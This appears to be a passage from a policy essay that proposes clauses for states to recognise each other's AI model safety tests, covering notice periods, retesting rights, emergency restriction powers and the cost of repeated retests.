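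3. Notice: A tells B within two working days if it learns of a significant change to the model, a serious incident or a suspected error in the test. It has ten days to report a change in its own access, funding, leadership or independence. A's contract with the developer must require the developer to tell A about changes and incidents.
4. Data: A keeps the record of every attempt for ten years and gives B enough of it to recalculate the result. If the record is secret, B's cleared staff may read it at A's institute.
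5. Retesting: B may ask for a new test after any notice, and once a year without giving a reason.
6. Safeguard: B may restrict a model at once if it has evidence of a serious risk to its residents, whatever A found. It must give A its reasons within five days, and the restriction lapses after 60 days unless B renews it with evidence.
7. Suspension: B may stop accepting one kind of test, or all of A's tests, until A has corrected a stated fault. A prompt warning from A is not a fault.
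8. Models already on the market: If acceptance ends without new evidence of danger, the model may stay on sale for 90 days while an institute retests it. If a corrected result is over B's threshold, B may require stronger safeguards, limit the model to approved customers or order its withdrawal.

The safeguard clause is likely to cause the most argument. Developers could fairly say that recognition is of little use if B can block a model whenever it likes, perhaps to protect a local competitor. But few ministers would sign an agreement that made them wait for A's permission during an emergency. Requiring evidence and a renewal after 60 days makes the power harder to abuse without delaying its first use.

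The last clause has a precedent in the Code's "similarly safe" exemption. If the model used for comparison no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or do the work it skipped. This grace period is sensible if hospitals depend on the developer's model and nobody has found it dangerous, but six months seems too long when a corrected test shows that the model is dangerous.

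None of this works well for an open-weight model, because B can't recall downloaded copies. B should therefore demand stronger evidence before such a model is released, including the results of attempts to retrain it and remove its safeguards.

### How much retesting recognition can bear

Suppose testing a new model would take each of ten states 20 working days. If they all accept one institute's result, they save 180 of the 200 days. The developer then updates the model four times in a year. If every state uses its right to retest in full after each update, the retests take 800 days, and recognition has saved very little. If one institute instead runs a two-day check after each update, and only one of the checks leads to a full retest, testing the four updates takes 28 days in total.

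Separate retests also produce more false alarms, which the developer might spend the year answering. If ten states each run an unchanged model with a true success rate of 30% ten times, and each uses the five-success trigger described above, there is about an 80% chance that at least one state will call for a full reassessment.

Sharing one retest would avoid most of this, but if the original institute carries it out, it may repeat any mistake it made the first time. Another member should do the full retests, even though it will need time to learn the set-up. Any state that still wants its own test could pay for it. The payment wouldn't make up for the developer's work in giving access, so the agreement should also limit how often a state can request a test without giving a reason.

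Anthropic suggests that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release. For recognition, this would be safe only if someone checked that each new model belonged in the category, which the two-day test could do.

The states should also avoid discouraging repairs. If every update suspended recognition, a developer that had found a flaw in its safeguards might delay the fix until the next major release. An update that only strengthens safeguards should go out immediately, with the light check afterwards.
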